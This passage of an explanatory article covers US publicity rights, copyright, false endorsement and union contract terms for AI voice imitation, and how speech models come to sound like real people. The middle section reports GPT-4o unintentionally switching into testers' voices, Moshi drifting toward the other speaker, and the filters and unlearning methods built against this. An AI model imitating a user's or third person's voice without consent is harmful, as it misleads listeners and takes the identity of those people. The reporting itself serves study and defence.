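# AI imitation of voices and likenesses under publicity rights and performers' union contracts

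## The laws and contracts that can protect a voice

Speech models, AI systems that generate spoken or sung audio, can produce a voice that listeners take for a particular person's. US law has no single rule for this. The person's main protection is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness, voice and other marks of identity. Performers who work under union contracts are also protected by terms on AI copies of a performer, which their unions have bargained for since 2023. Judges, legislators and negotiators wrote most of these rules with deliberate copying in mind. It is much less clear how the rules apply when an AI voice resembles someone its developer never set out to copy.

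In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT, and many listeners thought that one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. OpenAI paused the voice about a week later. Johansson then said publicly that she had turned down an offer to voice the system. OpenAI replied that Sky was the voice of another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson, and that it had never meant the voice to resemble hers. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in another dispute over an AI voice, a California judge has since overruled Google's demurrer (a request to throw out claims as legally insufficient) in a suit by the former NPR host David Greene over a voice in the company's NotebookLM tool.

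Accounts differ on whether Sky's resemblance to a real person was accidental. "Unintended imitation" means any such resemblance that the developer did not aim for, whatever its technical cause.

### The right of publicity

The right of publicity grew out of privacy law. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in the *Harvard Law Review* for a right "to be let alone". In 1902 New York's highest court refused to recognize such a right for Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a company had put on 25,000 posters for Franklin Mills flour. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how the backlash led to a statute the following year. The current version, sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law, forbids using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent.

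Privacy law covered Roberson's complaint well enough, but it served film stars and athletes poorly because they wanted publicity and wanted to charge for it. In 1953 the federal appeals court in New York decided *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum*, a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over whether a baseball player could sell one of them the exclusive use of his photograph. If the player had only a right to be left alone, his contract was little more than a promise not to complain, and the company could not use it to stop a rival. The court held that a man has a separate right in "the publicity value of his photograph", which he can license exclusively. Judge Jerome Frank named it the right of publicity.

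The older privacy claim still exists alongside the right of publicity. In 1960, the legal scholar William Prosser divided American privacy law into four wrongs, one of which was the appropriation of a person's name or likeness. This claim protects the victim's dignity and peace of mind, while the right of publicity protects commercial value. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) notes that some courts distinguish the two and others use the names interchangeably. The difference matters to people who are not famous because anyone can bring the privacy claim in most places, though some states require proof that the name or likeness already had value.

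A plaintiff in a publicity case typically has to show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity for commercial advantage without consent, and that harm followed. For an AI voice, the hard part is deciding whether the defendant "used" the plaintiff's identity. Suppose a company hires one actress and the public hears another. The elements as courts usually state them do not settle whether the company has used the second actress's identity or only the first one's voice.

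The right of publicity also has different legal sources in different states. Some states have a common-law right developed by judges, some have a statute, and some have both. California has both, and they differ. Section 3344 of its Civil Code, enacted in 1971, covers the knowing use of another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in advertising or products. A successful plaintiff gets $750 or actual damages, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. The common-law claim is broader. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the leading sound-alike case, the court read "voice" in the statute to mean the plaintiff's actual voice, and Bette Midler won under the common law instead. New York has no common-law right, so a plaintiff there must meet the terms of the statute. Statutory wording can decide a case about unintended imitation. For example, a developer who arrived at a resemblance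 by accident could argue that the use was not "knowing" under section 3344.

Outside these two states, coverage is uneven. Rijo cites a Congressional Research Service analysis in which 35 states recognised the right as of 2020 and 25 had statutes. In 2024 the Copyright Office listed Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina among the states with neither version, and called the position in Colorado, Delaware and Oregon unclear. Illinois protects any attribute that identifies a person to an ordinary viewer or listener, and Indiana's statute extends to gestures and mannerisms. Arizona, by contrast, has a statute for soldiers, and Texas has one for people who have died. Pennsylvania and Ohio require that the person's identity have commercial value. Some states do not protect voices, and some of those that do protect only distinctive and well-known ones. Protection after death lasts 20 years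 in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Indiana and potentially for ever in Tennessee. States also differ on who may sue. Ohio's statute is for people who live or lived in the state, while Washington's covers people wherever they live.

A narrator whose voice is used in a product sold nationwide may have a good claim in one state and none in another. The narrator may also struggle to meet the commercial use requirement, which in many states means advertising, merchandise or something similar. The classic voice cases concerned advertisements, but an AI voice is often the product itself or part of it. California's statute does at least mention products.

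Congress has never enacted a general right of publicity, but it has considered a narrower right over digital replicas, which are computer-made versions of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. The NO FAKES Act, a bill to create that right, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on September 30, Raw Story reported in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

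### Why copyright and trademark law leave a gap

Copyright covers recordings of a voice, but not the voice itself. It protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible form, such as an audio file, and a voice is neither a work nor fixed. The speaker may not own the rights to the recording, since they often belong to a label, studio or publisher.

Federal copyright law expressly allows people to imitate a sound recording. The owner of a recording can stop others from copying or remixing its actual sounds. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, in GovInfo's official text, that right does not cover a separate recording made entirely of new sounds, even one that deliberately imitates the original. *Sound Recordings*, a University of Oregon textbook chapter, explains that the rule dates from the Sound Recording Act of 1971, which created federal copyright in recordings. A band may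 therefore record a note-for-note cover in the original singer's manner without infringing the copyright in the original recording, although it still needs permission to use the song.

Whether a recording infringes an earlier one depends on how it was made, however similar the two sound. A federal court in California drew this distinction in 1974 in *United States v. Taxe*, a case about re-recorded music, in an opinion available as Counsel Stack's *Memorandum Opinion re Jury Instructions*. Someone who re-records a tape and alters it infringes even if the result sounds different, while someone who hires a perfect mimic does not. A speech model normally generates new audio instead of replaying stored clips, so its output is closer to the mimic's.

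In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), the federal trial court in Manhattan applied this thinking to AI. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that the text-to-speech company Lovo had cloned their voices from recordings and offered the clones to subscribers under invented names. They argued that the clones infringed their copyright by reproducing the pitch, timbre, cadence, breathiness and other qualities of their voices. The judge answered that copyright "does not extend to this kind of imperfect mimicry" and that the actors were in substance asking for copyright in their voices. Crowell's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) reports that the court allowed the actors to amend their claim that Lovo had infringed by training its system on their recordings. That claim depends on the company's use of the recordings, so it would not help someone who merely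 sounds like the output. The actors' claims under New York's Civil Rights Law also went forward.

A defendant can also invoke the copyright rule against state-law claims. Under preemption, federal law displaces state claims covering the same ground, and the defendant would argue that Congress, having left vocal imitation free, left it free for all purposes. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has rejected this argument twice in voice cases. A federal court in Michigan accepted a version of it in 2008, when the band the Romantics sued over a video game, though the "distinctive sound" in that case belonged more to one copyrighted song than to the band. The Copyright Office agrees with the Ninth Circuit, reasoning that copyright does not cover voices, so a state law about them does not compete with it. That seems the better reading. Still, the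 Office thought the doubt serious enough to ask Congress to settle the question expressly, and New York and Louisiana have both copied the language of section 114(b) into their digital replica laws, apparently to avoid a conflict.

Trademark law adds a federal claim called false endorsement. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, makes a business liable for commercial conduct that is likely to confuse people about whether someone is connected with its goods or has approved them. The singer Tom Waits won on this ground, among others, after Frito-Lay used a sound-alike in an advertisement. The claim is available in every state, and the statute's text does not mention the defendant's intent, which could help someone who was imitated unintentionally.

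False endorsement claims under the Lanham Act mostly help celebrities, however. Most federal courts require evidence that consumers know who the plaintiff is, because people can't be misled about an endorsement by someone they have never heard of. A working voice actor may have millions of listeners, almost none of whom know the actor's name. Lehrman and Sage lost their Lanham Act claims at the same stage as their claims about the cloned voices.

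### Union contracts

A collective bargaining agreement is a contract between a union and an employer, or an association that bargains for many employers, that sets minimum terms for a defined class of work. The main union for American performers is SAG-AFTRA, which represents screen actors, broadcasters, recording artists and voice actors. It signs a separate agreement for each part of the industry. In December 2023, after a strike that lasted months, its members ratified a film and television agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. The agreement included terms on consent and pay for digital replicas. Under the advertising contracts of April 2025, a producer must give 48 hours' notice before creating or using a performer's replica and must get written consent. If the replica replaces in-person work, the performer earns one and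 a half times the minimum session fee.

A performers' union contract binds the companies that sign it or authorise an association to sign for them. Performers who never joined the union are entitled to the same minimum terms as members, because under the National Labor Relations Act, the federal statute on private-sector unions, a recognised union bargains for everyone in the group of jobs that the contract covers.

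Suppose a little-known voice actor records a commercial for an advertising agency that has signed the union contract. If the agency wants to build a replica of her voice, it must notify her, ask for her consent, and pay her. She does not have to be famous, live in a particular state, or prove that any listener would recognise her. If a software company with no union contract releases an assistant that sounds just like her, she has no claim under the agreement because the company is not a party to it. She needs a right that binds everyone, which for a voice means the right of publicity or one of the newer replica statutes. That protection varies by state and has gaps.

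People can license their right of publicity, so they can also sign most of it away in a contract. The Copyright Office describes performers' contracts that range from permission for a single use to a permanent, exclusive assignment. A union agreement sets minimum terms for those individual contracts for the work it covers. The Office doubted that similar agreements would spread to many industries beyond entertainment.

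### Four views of what should govern AI voices

Commentators draw different conclusions from this patchwork, and some think the old precedents are enough. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor specialising in the right of publicity, told the Copyright Office that the people imitated in two incidents of 2023, an advertisement with an AI-generated Tom Hanks and a song with the cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd, had "straightforward lawsuits" under state law, barring problems of jurisdiction. *Is This Real?* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, also treats the right of publicity as a working remedy for AI impersonation. The two incidents are among the easier cases because whoever made the advertisement and the song knew exactly whom they were copying.

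Others would allow unintended resemblances, because many people sound alike and a strong right for the famous could keep an unknown actress from using her own voice. After Vanna White, a television game show hostess, won the right to sue Samsung in 1992 over an advertisement with a robot in a blonde wig, Judge Alex Kozinski warned that the right of publicity had grown too broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a related free-speech objection to the NO FAKES Act. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues for the group that the act would add a layer of internet censorship. That objection applies to deliberate replicas as well.

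The argument for new statutes is that existing law leaves gaps. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that a federal law on digital replicas was urgently needed, and by June 2026 Hollywood, the record companies and major technology firms backed the NO FAKES Act, according to S&P Global (2026). But the Office wanted liability only for people who actually know they are distributing a replica of a particular individual, so a statute on that model would do little about a voice copied unintentionally.

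The remaining view is that bargaining works best, because performers and employers can agree on consent and pay in advance, in more detail than a legislature would attempt, and renegotiate every few years as the technology changes. SAG-AFTRA has taken this approach furthest, but it has also asked Congress for a federal statute.

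## How a speech model comes to sound like a real person

All four views depend on how much a developer can know about a voice and control it, which varies with how the voice came about. An AI voice may resemble a real person's because someone cloned that person on purpose, or because the developer hired an actor who happens to sound like them. The system may have invented or blended a voice close to theirs. The model may also have memorised the person's voice from its training data, or its own voice may have drifted mid-conversation. The evidence is strong for some of these causes and thin for others.

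### From recorded sound to new speech

Many speech models handle sound much as a language model handles text. A program called a codec cuts a recording into short steps and replaces each step with a set of whole numbers, called tokens. Each token points to an entry in a codebook, a learned table of sound patterns. The codec can also turn tokens back into sound. *RetroThinker* (2026) reports that the codec in Moshi, an open conversational model from the French lab Kyutai, produces eight tokens every 80 milliseconds, or 100 per second. NVIDIA's voice assistant, presented in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), uses 31 tokens for each 80-millisecond step. One token gives a rough version of the sound, and the rest gradually correct the remaining error.

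The model predicts tokens. During training it receives a token sequence, usually with the matching text, and estimates P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, text), the probability of each possible next token given the earlier tokens and the text. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numerical settings, so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. To generate speech, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same sentence can come out differently each time.

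The tokens carry the speaker's pitch and timbre as well as the words, and often the noise of the room. A model that predicts them well therefore has to continue the voice too. After a few seconds of a low, hoarse voice, the most likely next sounds are in that same voice.

### What sets the voice

Developers can set a speech model's voice by giving it a speaker embedding, a list of numbers computed from a recording to represent how the speaker sounds. The 2024 survey *Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications* describes supplying such a representation along with the text as the common approach. Two recordings of one person should produce embeddings that point in nearly the same direction, so researchers often compare voices by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is at most 1. This score depends on the network that computes the embeddings, so a 0.7 in one study may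 not mean the same as a 0.7 in another.

Another way is to put a short recording of the speaker at the start of the sequence and have the model continue it. NVIDIA's system does this with a three-second clip. The drawback is that the model may also copy features of the clip other than the voice. *RSE-TTS* (2026) lists recording faults and odd pauses among the problems, and proposes compressing the sample and its transcript into eight vectors (lists of numbers) instead. A developer who has more of a person's speech can also train the model on it. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish system with an "instant clone", which needs only a short sample, and a "professional clone", for which the developers train a small set of extra weights on one to five minutes of one voice.

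Some developers train models specifically to clone voices. According to the *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026), a model trained only on speech paired with text has no mechanism for taking a voice from a sample, so the MOSS-TTS team built training pairs from two clips of the same speaker. But next-token prediction can also produce this ability with little extra work. The speech model in *KALL-E* (2024) can mimic a speaker from a clip placed at the start of the sequence, without a separate component for representing speakers. So a model may be able to copy voices even if its developer did not set out to build a cloning feature.

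### Deliberate cloning

Deliberate cloning is the best documented of the five routes, since companies sell it as a product and researchers measure how well it works. NVIDIA's tests in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* included two other companies' systems, Qwen3-TTS and Chatterbox, which cloned speakers from a standard set of audiobook recordings. Genuine recordings of the speakers averaged 0.830 for similarity, while Qwen3-TTS's clones scored 0.827 and Chatterbox's scored 0.887. By this measure, good clones are already as close to a speaker as the speaker's own recordings are. A clone can score higher than a genuine recording, probably because it sticks closely to one sample while people sound a little different from one recording to the next.

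Whoever picks the voice sample normally knows whose voice it is, but that may be a customer rather than the developer. A company that lets anyone upload a clip will not know whose voices it is copying unless it checks. The video company HeyGen requires verified consent from the person before anyone clones their voice and lets that person have the voice removed later, according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026). It also adds an inaudible watermark to help trace the audio. If a developer skips such checks, it is foreseeable that a customer will clone someone without permission.

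### A hired actor who resembles someone

A developer can also record an actor with full consent and build a voice that faithfully reproduces the actor's. If the actor happens to sound like a film star, the product will too, even if the developer used no recordings of the star. OpenAI says it made Sky this way, and Google gives a similar account of its NotebookLM voice.

It is hard to establish whether a developer chose an actor for sounding like a star. The audio isn't enough to show this, because an actor chosen for a pleasant voice could produce an identical recording. The evidence is in casting notes, emails and instructions to the actor.

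The developer knows whose voice it recorded, and it has usually heard several candidates before choosing. It could play the finished voice to a panel of listeners and ask whether it reminds them of anyone. This test would probably catch a resemblance to a celebrity, as the public reaction to Sky suggests. It would be unlikely to catch a resemblance to an obscure narrator, because the panel would never have heard the narrator speak.

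### An invented or blended voice

Some systems invent voices that belong to no real person. Without a sample, the basic *KALL-E* model produces a plausible but more or less random voice that the user generally cannot reproduce. Its developers therefore added a component that turns each training speaker's embedding into a point, and trained it so that the points roughly follow a bell curve in every dimension. The system invents a voice by drawing a random point from that distribution, and can reproduce the voice later if the point is stored. Developers can also average the embeddings of several speakers, or design a voice to suit a description or a picture. HeyGen offers voices designed from an image, and presents them as a creative choice for the scene rather than a guess at how the pictured person really speaks.

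Any of these methods could produce a voice that sounds like a real person's. The model learned what voices sound like from real speakers, so the voices it invents fall within the range of real ones. Even if only one person in a million sounded enough like an invented voice to fool listeners, that would be more than 300 people in the United States. Such a match is plausible, but there is no well-established case of the public mistaking an invented voice for a particular person's.

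When a developer generates a new voice, it doesn't know whom the voice resembles and has no register of the world's voices to check. It can compare the voice with those of its training speakers and of well-known people, which would catch the resemblances most likely to cause trouble. Saving the random point used to generate the voice would also help the developer show later that the voice came from a random draw.

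A system may have less variety than its developer supposes. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) measured the voices that OmniVoice, a text-to-speech model, produces when it has no instructions about the speaker. On the similarity scale used, two strangers scored 0.605 and two clips of the same person scored 0.853. In 33 of the model's 74 languages, the median similarity between clips was 0.75 or higher, so the model was using roughly one voice in each of them. That voice might be an average of many speakers, or it might be close to one person who dominated the recordings in that language. To find out which, a developer would have to compare the model's clips with the training data, because comparing the clips with each other can't distinguish the two.

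### A voice memorised from training data

Machine-learning researchers say a model has memorised a particular piece of training data when its weights allow it to reproduce that piece. A speech model could memorise a whole recording or just the way someone sounds.

A speech model can replay a real recording from its training data even when no one asks for it. The developers of the speech model Moshi found the audio segment that recurred most often in their training data, which was 16 seconds long, and then generated 100,000 clips to see how many reproduced it. With no prompt, an early version of the model produced an exact copy in 0.13 to 0.19 percent of clips at ordinary settings for randomness. When the developers supplied the segment's first three seconds, the model completed the rest at least 98 percent of the time. The copies disappeared once they removed repeated segments from the training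 data. This test was close to a worst case, since it used the most repeated segment.

It is harder to show that a model has memorised a voice than that it has memorised a recording. NVIDIA tested how well its speech generator kept to a voice over four turns of speech, starting each time from a three-second clip. The similarity score fell from 0.785 to 0.778 for speakers in the training data, and from 0.757 to 0.685 for new speakers. The weights seem to hold something that helps the model keep to voices from its training data. But the test always supplied a clip of the speaker, so it doesn't show that the model would produce a training speaker's voice without one. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) examines the related problem of how an outsider could tell, from a text-to-speech model's output alone, whether a given recording was in the data used to fine-tune it. A reliable method would help a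 narrator who suspects that a company trained a model on her audiobooks but has no access to its files.

When a speech model reproduces a voice it memorised, the imitation is only partly deliberate, because the developer chose to train on the recordings but did not choose to reproduce that speaker. The developer is also better placed than anyone else to detect the memorisation, because it holds the training data and can compare the model's default voices with the speakers it trained on. It can also remove duplicate recordings from the data. However, large collections of speech often lack speaker labels, so a match may identify the recording but not the speaker.

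After someone complains, a developer might try to make the model stop imitating their voice, which researchers call speaker unlearning. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) set out the problem for systems that clone a voice from a sample. It divides speakers into a "forget" set and a "remain" set. The model should still clone speakers in the remain set, but when given a sample from the forget set, it should read the text in some other voice. The replacement voice also has to vary, because if the model only shifted the pitch of a forgotten speaker, for example, a user could shift it back and recover the original.

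Early methods of stopping a model from cloning a particular person's voice required retraining and worked only for people in the training data. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) introduced a method that needs no retraining. It steers the model's internal activity away from the target's identity during generation, and leaves rhythm and emotion alone. They report that it works even for people whose voices the model never trained on, which matters because those people can also be cloned from a short sample. The method is aimed at requests to clone someone who has opted out. It would help a person who has noticed a resemblance and come forward, but it gives a developer no way to find people whom the model resembles by chance.

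### Drift during a conversation

The clearest example of unintended voice imitation comes from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. It handled text, images and sound in a single neural network. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried versions of it from early March to late June 2024. That August, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) disclosed that during testing the model had, in rare instances, unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In one example, described by the technology news site The Decoder, the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the tester's.

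OpenAI did not give the cause in the card, but next-token prediction may explain it. A system like this generates speech by continuing the conversation so far, which includes the user's speech. If the model misidentifies whose turn it is, the most likely next sounds may be more of the user talking.

OpenAI responded by training the model on examples of correct replies in a set of preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a filter that checks the output as the model generates it and blocks the speech if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset. On OpenAI's internal tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voice (a recall of 1.0). The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. About 4% of the filter's alarms were false in English and 5% in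 other languages (a precision of 0.96 and 0.95). OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was ending more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English.

These are good results, but the perfect recall is hard to interpret because OpenAI published it without the number of clips or a definition of "meaningful". The filter compares the output only with the approved preset voice. It can therefore stop the model from switching to the user's voice, but if the preset voice itself sounded exactly like a famous actress, the filter would pass it.

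OpenAI has since published less on the subject. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers newer voice models that listen and speak at the same time. Testers tried impersonation and voice cloning on them without the surrounding safeguards, and OpenAI classed both as "policy-compliant by default". This is reassuring about users who ask for a cloned voice, but less so about a model that changes voice unasked, because the card gives no figures for such drift or for any voice filter.

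The developers of Moshi, a speech model, measured how often its voice moves towards the other speaker's. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, and compared each of Moshi's segments with an early sample of each voice. In 133 of 10,382 segments, or 1.3 percent, Moshi's voice was closer to the other speaker's sample than to its own. Listeners may not notice a change in every such segment, so the rate of audible imitation may be much lower.

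To imitate a user, a model needs information about how the user sounds, and some models hold plenty of it. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) tested whether an observer could recognise users from a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while listening. The test measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a recognition test is tuned to make false matches and missed matches equally often. Guessing would give 50 percent. The rate was 28.5 percent for SALM-Duplex and 6.4 percent for Moshi, which amounts to near-perfect identification. The researchers were concerned about privacy law, and their result shows that Moshi has the information it would need to imitate a user, but not that the user's identity reaches the output.

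Drift also gets worse with time. Moshi's developers found no increase, but they reported results only for segments starting within the first 45 seconds. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise credited Moshi with consistent speech across monologues of several minutes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did find an increase in longer conversations. For *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, they ran 90 simulated English conversations of up to ten minutes with each of four models, and compared the voice in every later minute with the model's own first minute.

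| Model | Similarity in minute 2 | Similarity in the last minute measured |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.734 (minute 10) |
| Moshi | 0.682 | 0.560 (minute 9) |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.284 (minute 10) |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.234 (minute 10) |

The lowest similarity scores overstate the danger of imitation. By the tenth minute, a transcription program could hardly match the speech of PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat to the intended words, so their voices were mostly breaking down. PersonaPlex's sixth minute is more worrying, because its similarity score had dropped to 0.556 while its word error rate was only 12 percent. It was speaking fairly clearly in a noticeably altered voice. Kim and colleagues showed that models drift from their assigned voices, but they didn't compare the new voice with the user's or anyone else's, so their experiment doesn't show whose voice, if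 anyone's, the models came to resemble.

Drift also occurs outside conversation. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) reports that similarity to the reference voice, measured in two-second pieces, declined over long synthetic passages in every system tested. A narration tool's voice could therefore drift during an audiobook, even with no second speaker to imitate. Automatic detection tools are at an early stage. The benchmark in *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) has 128 samples, which its creators made by joining segments of steady, abruptly changing or gradually morphing voices.

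Conversational speech models have been documented drifting into the user's voice, though this was rare where anyone measured how often it happened. They could plausibly drift into a third person's voice too, but this has not been documented. Since August 2024, any developer of such a model could have known that it might imitate the user, and could have tested for this by comparing its output with both the assigned voice and the user's.

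Developers can also reduce drift. Kim and colleagues trained models to behave late in a long conversation as they do in a short one, and compressed the older parts of the conversation. With both changes, PersonaPlex had a similarity score of 0.587 in the twentieth minute, about twice the unmodified model's score in the tenth.

A system's design can also keep it from copying the user's voice. In NVIDIA's assistant, a language model takes in the user's speech and writes a reply as text, which a separately trained generator reads aloud. The generator receives only that text, some timing signals and the three-second clip that sets its voice, so it cannot copy the user's. Its voice can still drift, as the four-turn test showed.

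## The sound-alike cases, and the argument that they cover machines

People who think existing law can handle AI voices rely mainly on two cases from before speech models could imitate a voice convincingly. In both, an advertiser knew that a famous singer would not do its commercial and paid someone else to imitate the singer. Both singers sued and won. The argument is that they won because a company had taken their identity, and that it makes no difference whether the company used a backing singer or software.

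### Midler v. Ford

In 1985 Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made nineteen television commercials for the Lincoln Mercury, using hit songs that young professionals would remember from college. The agency tried to hire the singers who made the songs popular. In ten cases it failed and used sound-alikes. Judge John Noonan described one of those ten in the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988).

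The agency had sold Ford on the idea by playing an edited version of Bette Midler's 1973 recording of "Do You Want To Dance". It then called Midler's manager, who turned the job down after learning it was a commercial. The agency next approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. It told her it wanted someone who could sound like Midler's recording, and hired her after hearing an unaccompanied demo. Before the recording, the agency played her Midler's version and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record", but to leave out a few "aahs" that didn't suit a car commercial.

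People told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her, and Hedwig's friends told her they had thought the singer was Midler. Ford had not used Midler's name or picture, and the agency had a licence for the song, so Midler could sue only over the imitation of her voice. The trial judge compared the defendants' conduct to that "of the average thief" but could find no legal principle against imitating a voice, and so ruled for them without a trial.

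The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. Noonan relied on a 1974 case in which the racing driver Lothar Motschenbacher sued over a cigarette commercial that showed his car. The advertiser had changed the car's number and viewers could not make out the driver's face, but some recognised the markings and correctly concluded that he was inside. The court held that California law protects the attributes of a person's identity, even when the person is not visible. Noonan reasoned that a voice identifies someone better than the paint on a car does. "A voice is as distinctive and personal as a face," he wrote, and people recognise a friend on the telephone from a few words.

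Noonan also reasoned that Midler's voice must have been worth something to the defendants, because they had tried to hire her and then told a sound-alike to imitate her. He put the value of what they took at the price Midler could have charged for singing the commercial herself.

Under the court's narrow rule, a seller commits a tort (a civil wrong) in California if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court declined to hold that every imitation of a voice in advertising is unlawful. The case went back for trial, and Midler won. Company officials conceded at trial that the agency had told Hedwig to imitate her, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

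### Why the statute did not help her

The Ninth Circuit held that section 3344 of California's Civil Code did not apply to Midler's case, even though it expressly mentions voices, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The court also took the word "likeness" in the statute to mean a visual image. But the statute describes its remedies as cumulative, meaning that they add to whatever rights a person already has, so Midler could still bring a claim under the common law, and she won.

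How this reading applies to AI depends on where the voice came from. When a company hires a human sound-alike, the voice belongs to the sound-alike, as it did to Hedwig in Midler's case. Software builds a clone from the singer's own recordings, and nobody else performs, so the singer could argue that the clone is her "voice" under the statute. The company would reply that the software generated sounds she never sang. The singer seems to have the stronger argument, because the court rejected Midler's statutory claim on the ground that the voice was another person's.

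The statute is much less useful against the other kinds of AI voice. If a developer records an actor who happens to sound like a star, the voice is the actor's, as it was Hedwig's, and the star has only the common-law claim. A new voice generated by the system is nobody's actual voice, even if it resembles someone's by chance.

### Waits v. Frito-Lay

The Ninth Circuit's *Tom Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc.* (1992) gives the fullest account of what a voice claim requires. Waits has a raspy singing voice and had said publicly for years that musicians should not do commercials. In 1988 the agency Tracy-Locke wrote a radio commercial for a new kind of Doritos corn chip that drew on Waits's song "Step Right Up", a parody of sales patter. The agency first tried a singer with a deep, bluesy voice, but executives didn't like the result. It then auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent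 ten years with his band perfecting an imitation of Waits.

The agency's staff knew this was risky. The commercial's musical director warned Carter that he would probably lose the job because he sounded too much like Waits. The executive producer, who had once tried to hire Waits for a Diet Coke commercial, asked Carter at the recording session to tone the imitation down. Nobody liked that version, so the producer recorded another singer as a precaution. On the day of release, a manager spoke by telephone for ten minutes with the agency's lawyer, but asked only about capturing the feeling of Waits's music and never mentioned that the singer sounded like him. The agency offered Frito-Lay both recordings, warned it about Carter's, and promised to pay if anyone sued. Frito-Lay chose Carter's, and more than 250 radio stations broadcast it.

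A jury found for Waits, and the defendants appealed, partly over the jury instructions. They admitted copying Waits's style but denied copying his voice. They had wanted the judge to tell jurors that nobody owns a singer's style, which includes the mood, phrasing and timing of a performance. The judge had refused, and the Ninth Circuit found no error, because Waits's own lawyer had agreed that anyone could use his style and the judge had told jurors to consider only his voice on this claim.

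The judge had also told the jurors that people who knew Waits's voice had to have believed he was singing, and that it was not enough for listeners to be reminded of him. The Ninth Circuit said this effectively added a requirement of actual confusion to the *Midler* rule, but expressed no view on whether the addition was correct.

Voice and style are harder to separate in a speech model, which can pick up both from the same recordings. A narration tool that copied a well-known reader's pauses and emphasis but spoke with a different timbre would probably be lawful under *Waits*. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), David Greene alleges in his suit against Google that the NotebookLM voice has his "sound, tone, cadence, and mannerisms". Google could argue that the last two are style rather than voice.

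The defendants also objected to the judge's instruction that a voice is distinctive if people can distinguish it from other singers' voices, or if its qualities identify it with a particular singer. Their experts testified that distinctiveness is separate from recognition, which depends on what the listener expects to hear and is more likely when the style is similar. The Ninth Circuit found no legal basis for separating the two. But the experts may well be right about how people recognise voices, and their point is relevant to Sky. People who heard a friendly AI assistant in 2024 may have been readier to hear Scarlett Johansson because she had played one.

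The last dispute was over how well known a singer's voice must be. The trial judge had said that a voice is widely known if a large number of people know it across a relatively large area. The defendants, who portrayed Waits as a cult figure, wanted to exclude singers whom only their own fans would recognise. The Ninth Circuit rejected this because it would have left many popular singers who are not superstars without protection. The court said that fame is relative and that a less famous plaintiff gets less in damages.

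The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation for the imitation of his voice: $100,000 for the market value of his services, $75,000 for harm to his goodwill and future publicity value, and $200,000 for injured feelings. Waits testified that he had spent days calling friends to say that the singer wasn't him, and the court accepted that the commercial had made him look like a hypocrite. The jury added $2 million in punitive damages, $1.5 million of it against the agency. The Ninth Circuit upheld all of these awards and struck out only a separate $100,000 under the federal trademark statute, because it duplicated the payment for his services.

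The punitive damages depended on the defendants' state of mind. California allows them for malice, which includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of someone's rights. The court had decided *Midler* three months before the agency made the commercial, and the agency's staff knew about the decision. The court said they had "knowingly" taken "a calculated risk". A developer that had no idea its product sounded like anyone would not face punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the total award.

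### How earlier courts divided

Before *Midler*, performers usually sued for unfair competition, a claim that one business has wrongly taken another's trade. Courts disagreed about whether this claim covered an imitated voice.

Bert Lahr, the comic actor who played the Cowardly Lion in *The Wizard of Oz*, sued the maker of Lestoil, a household cleaner, over a commercial in which a cartoon duck spoke in an imitation of his voice. A trial judge dismissed the complaint, but in *Bert Lahr v. Adell Chemical Co., Inc* (1962), the First Circuit Court of Appeals allowed the unfair competition claim to proceed because the commercial could have saturated Lahr's audience and shrunk the market for his own performances.

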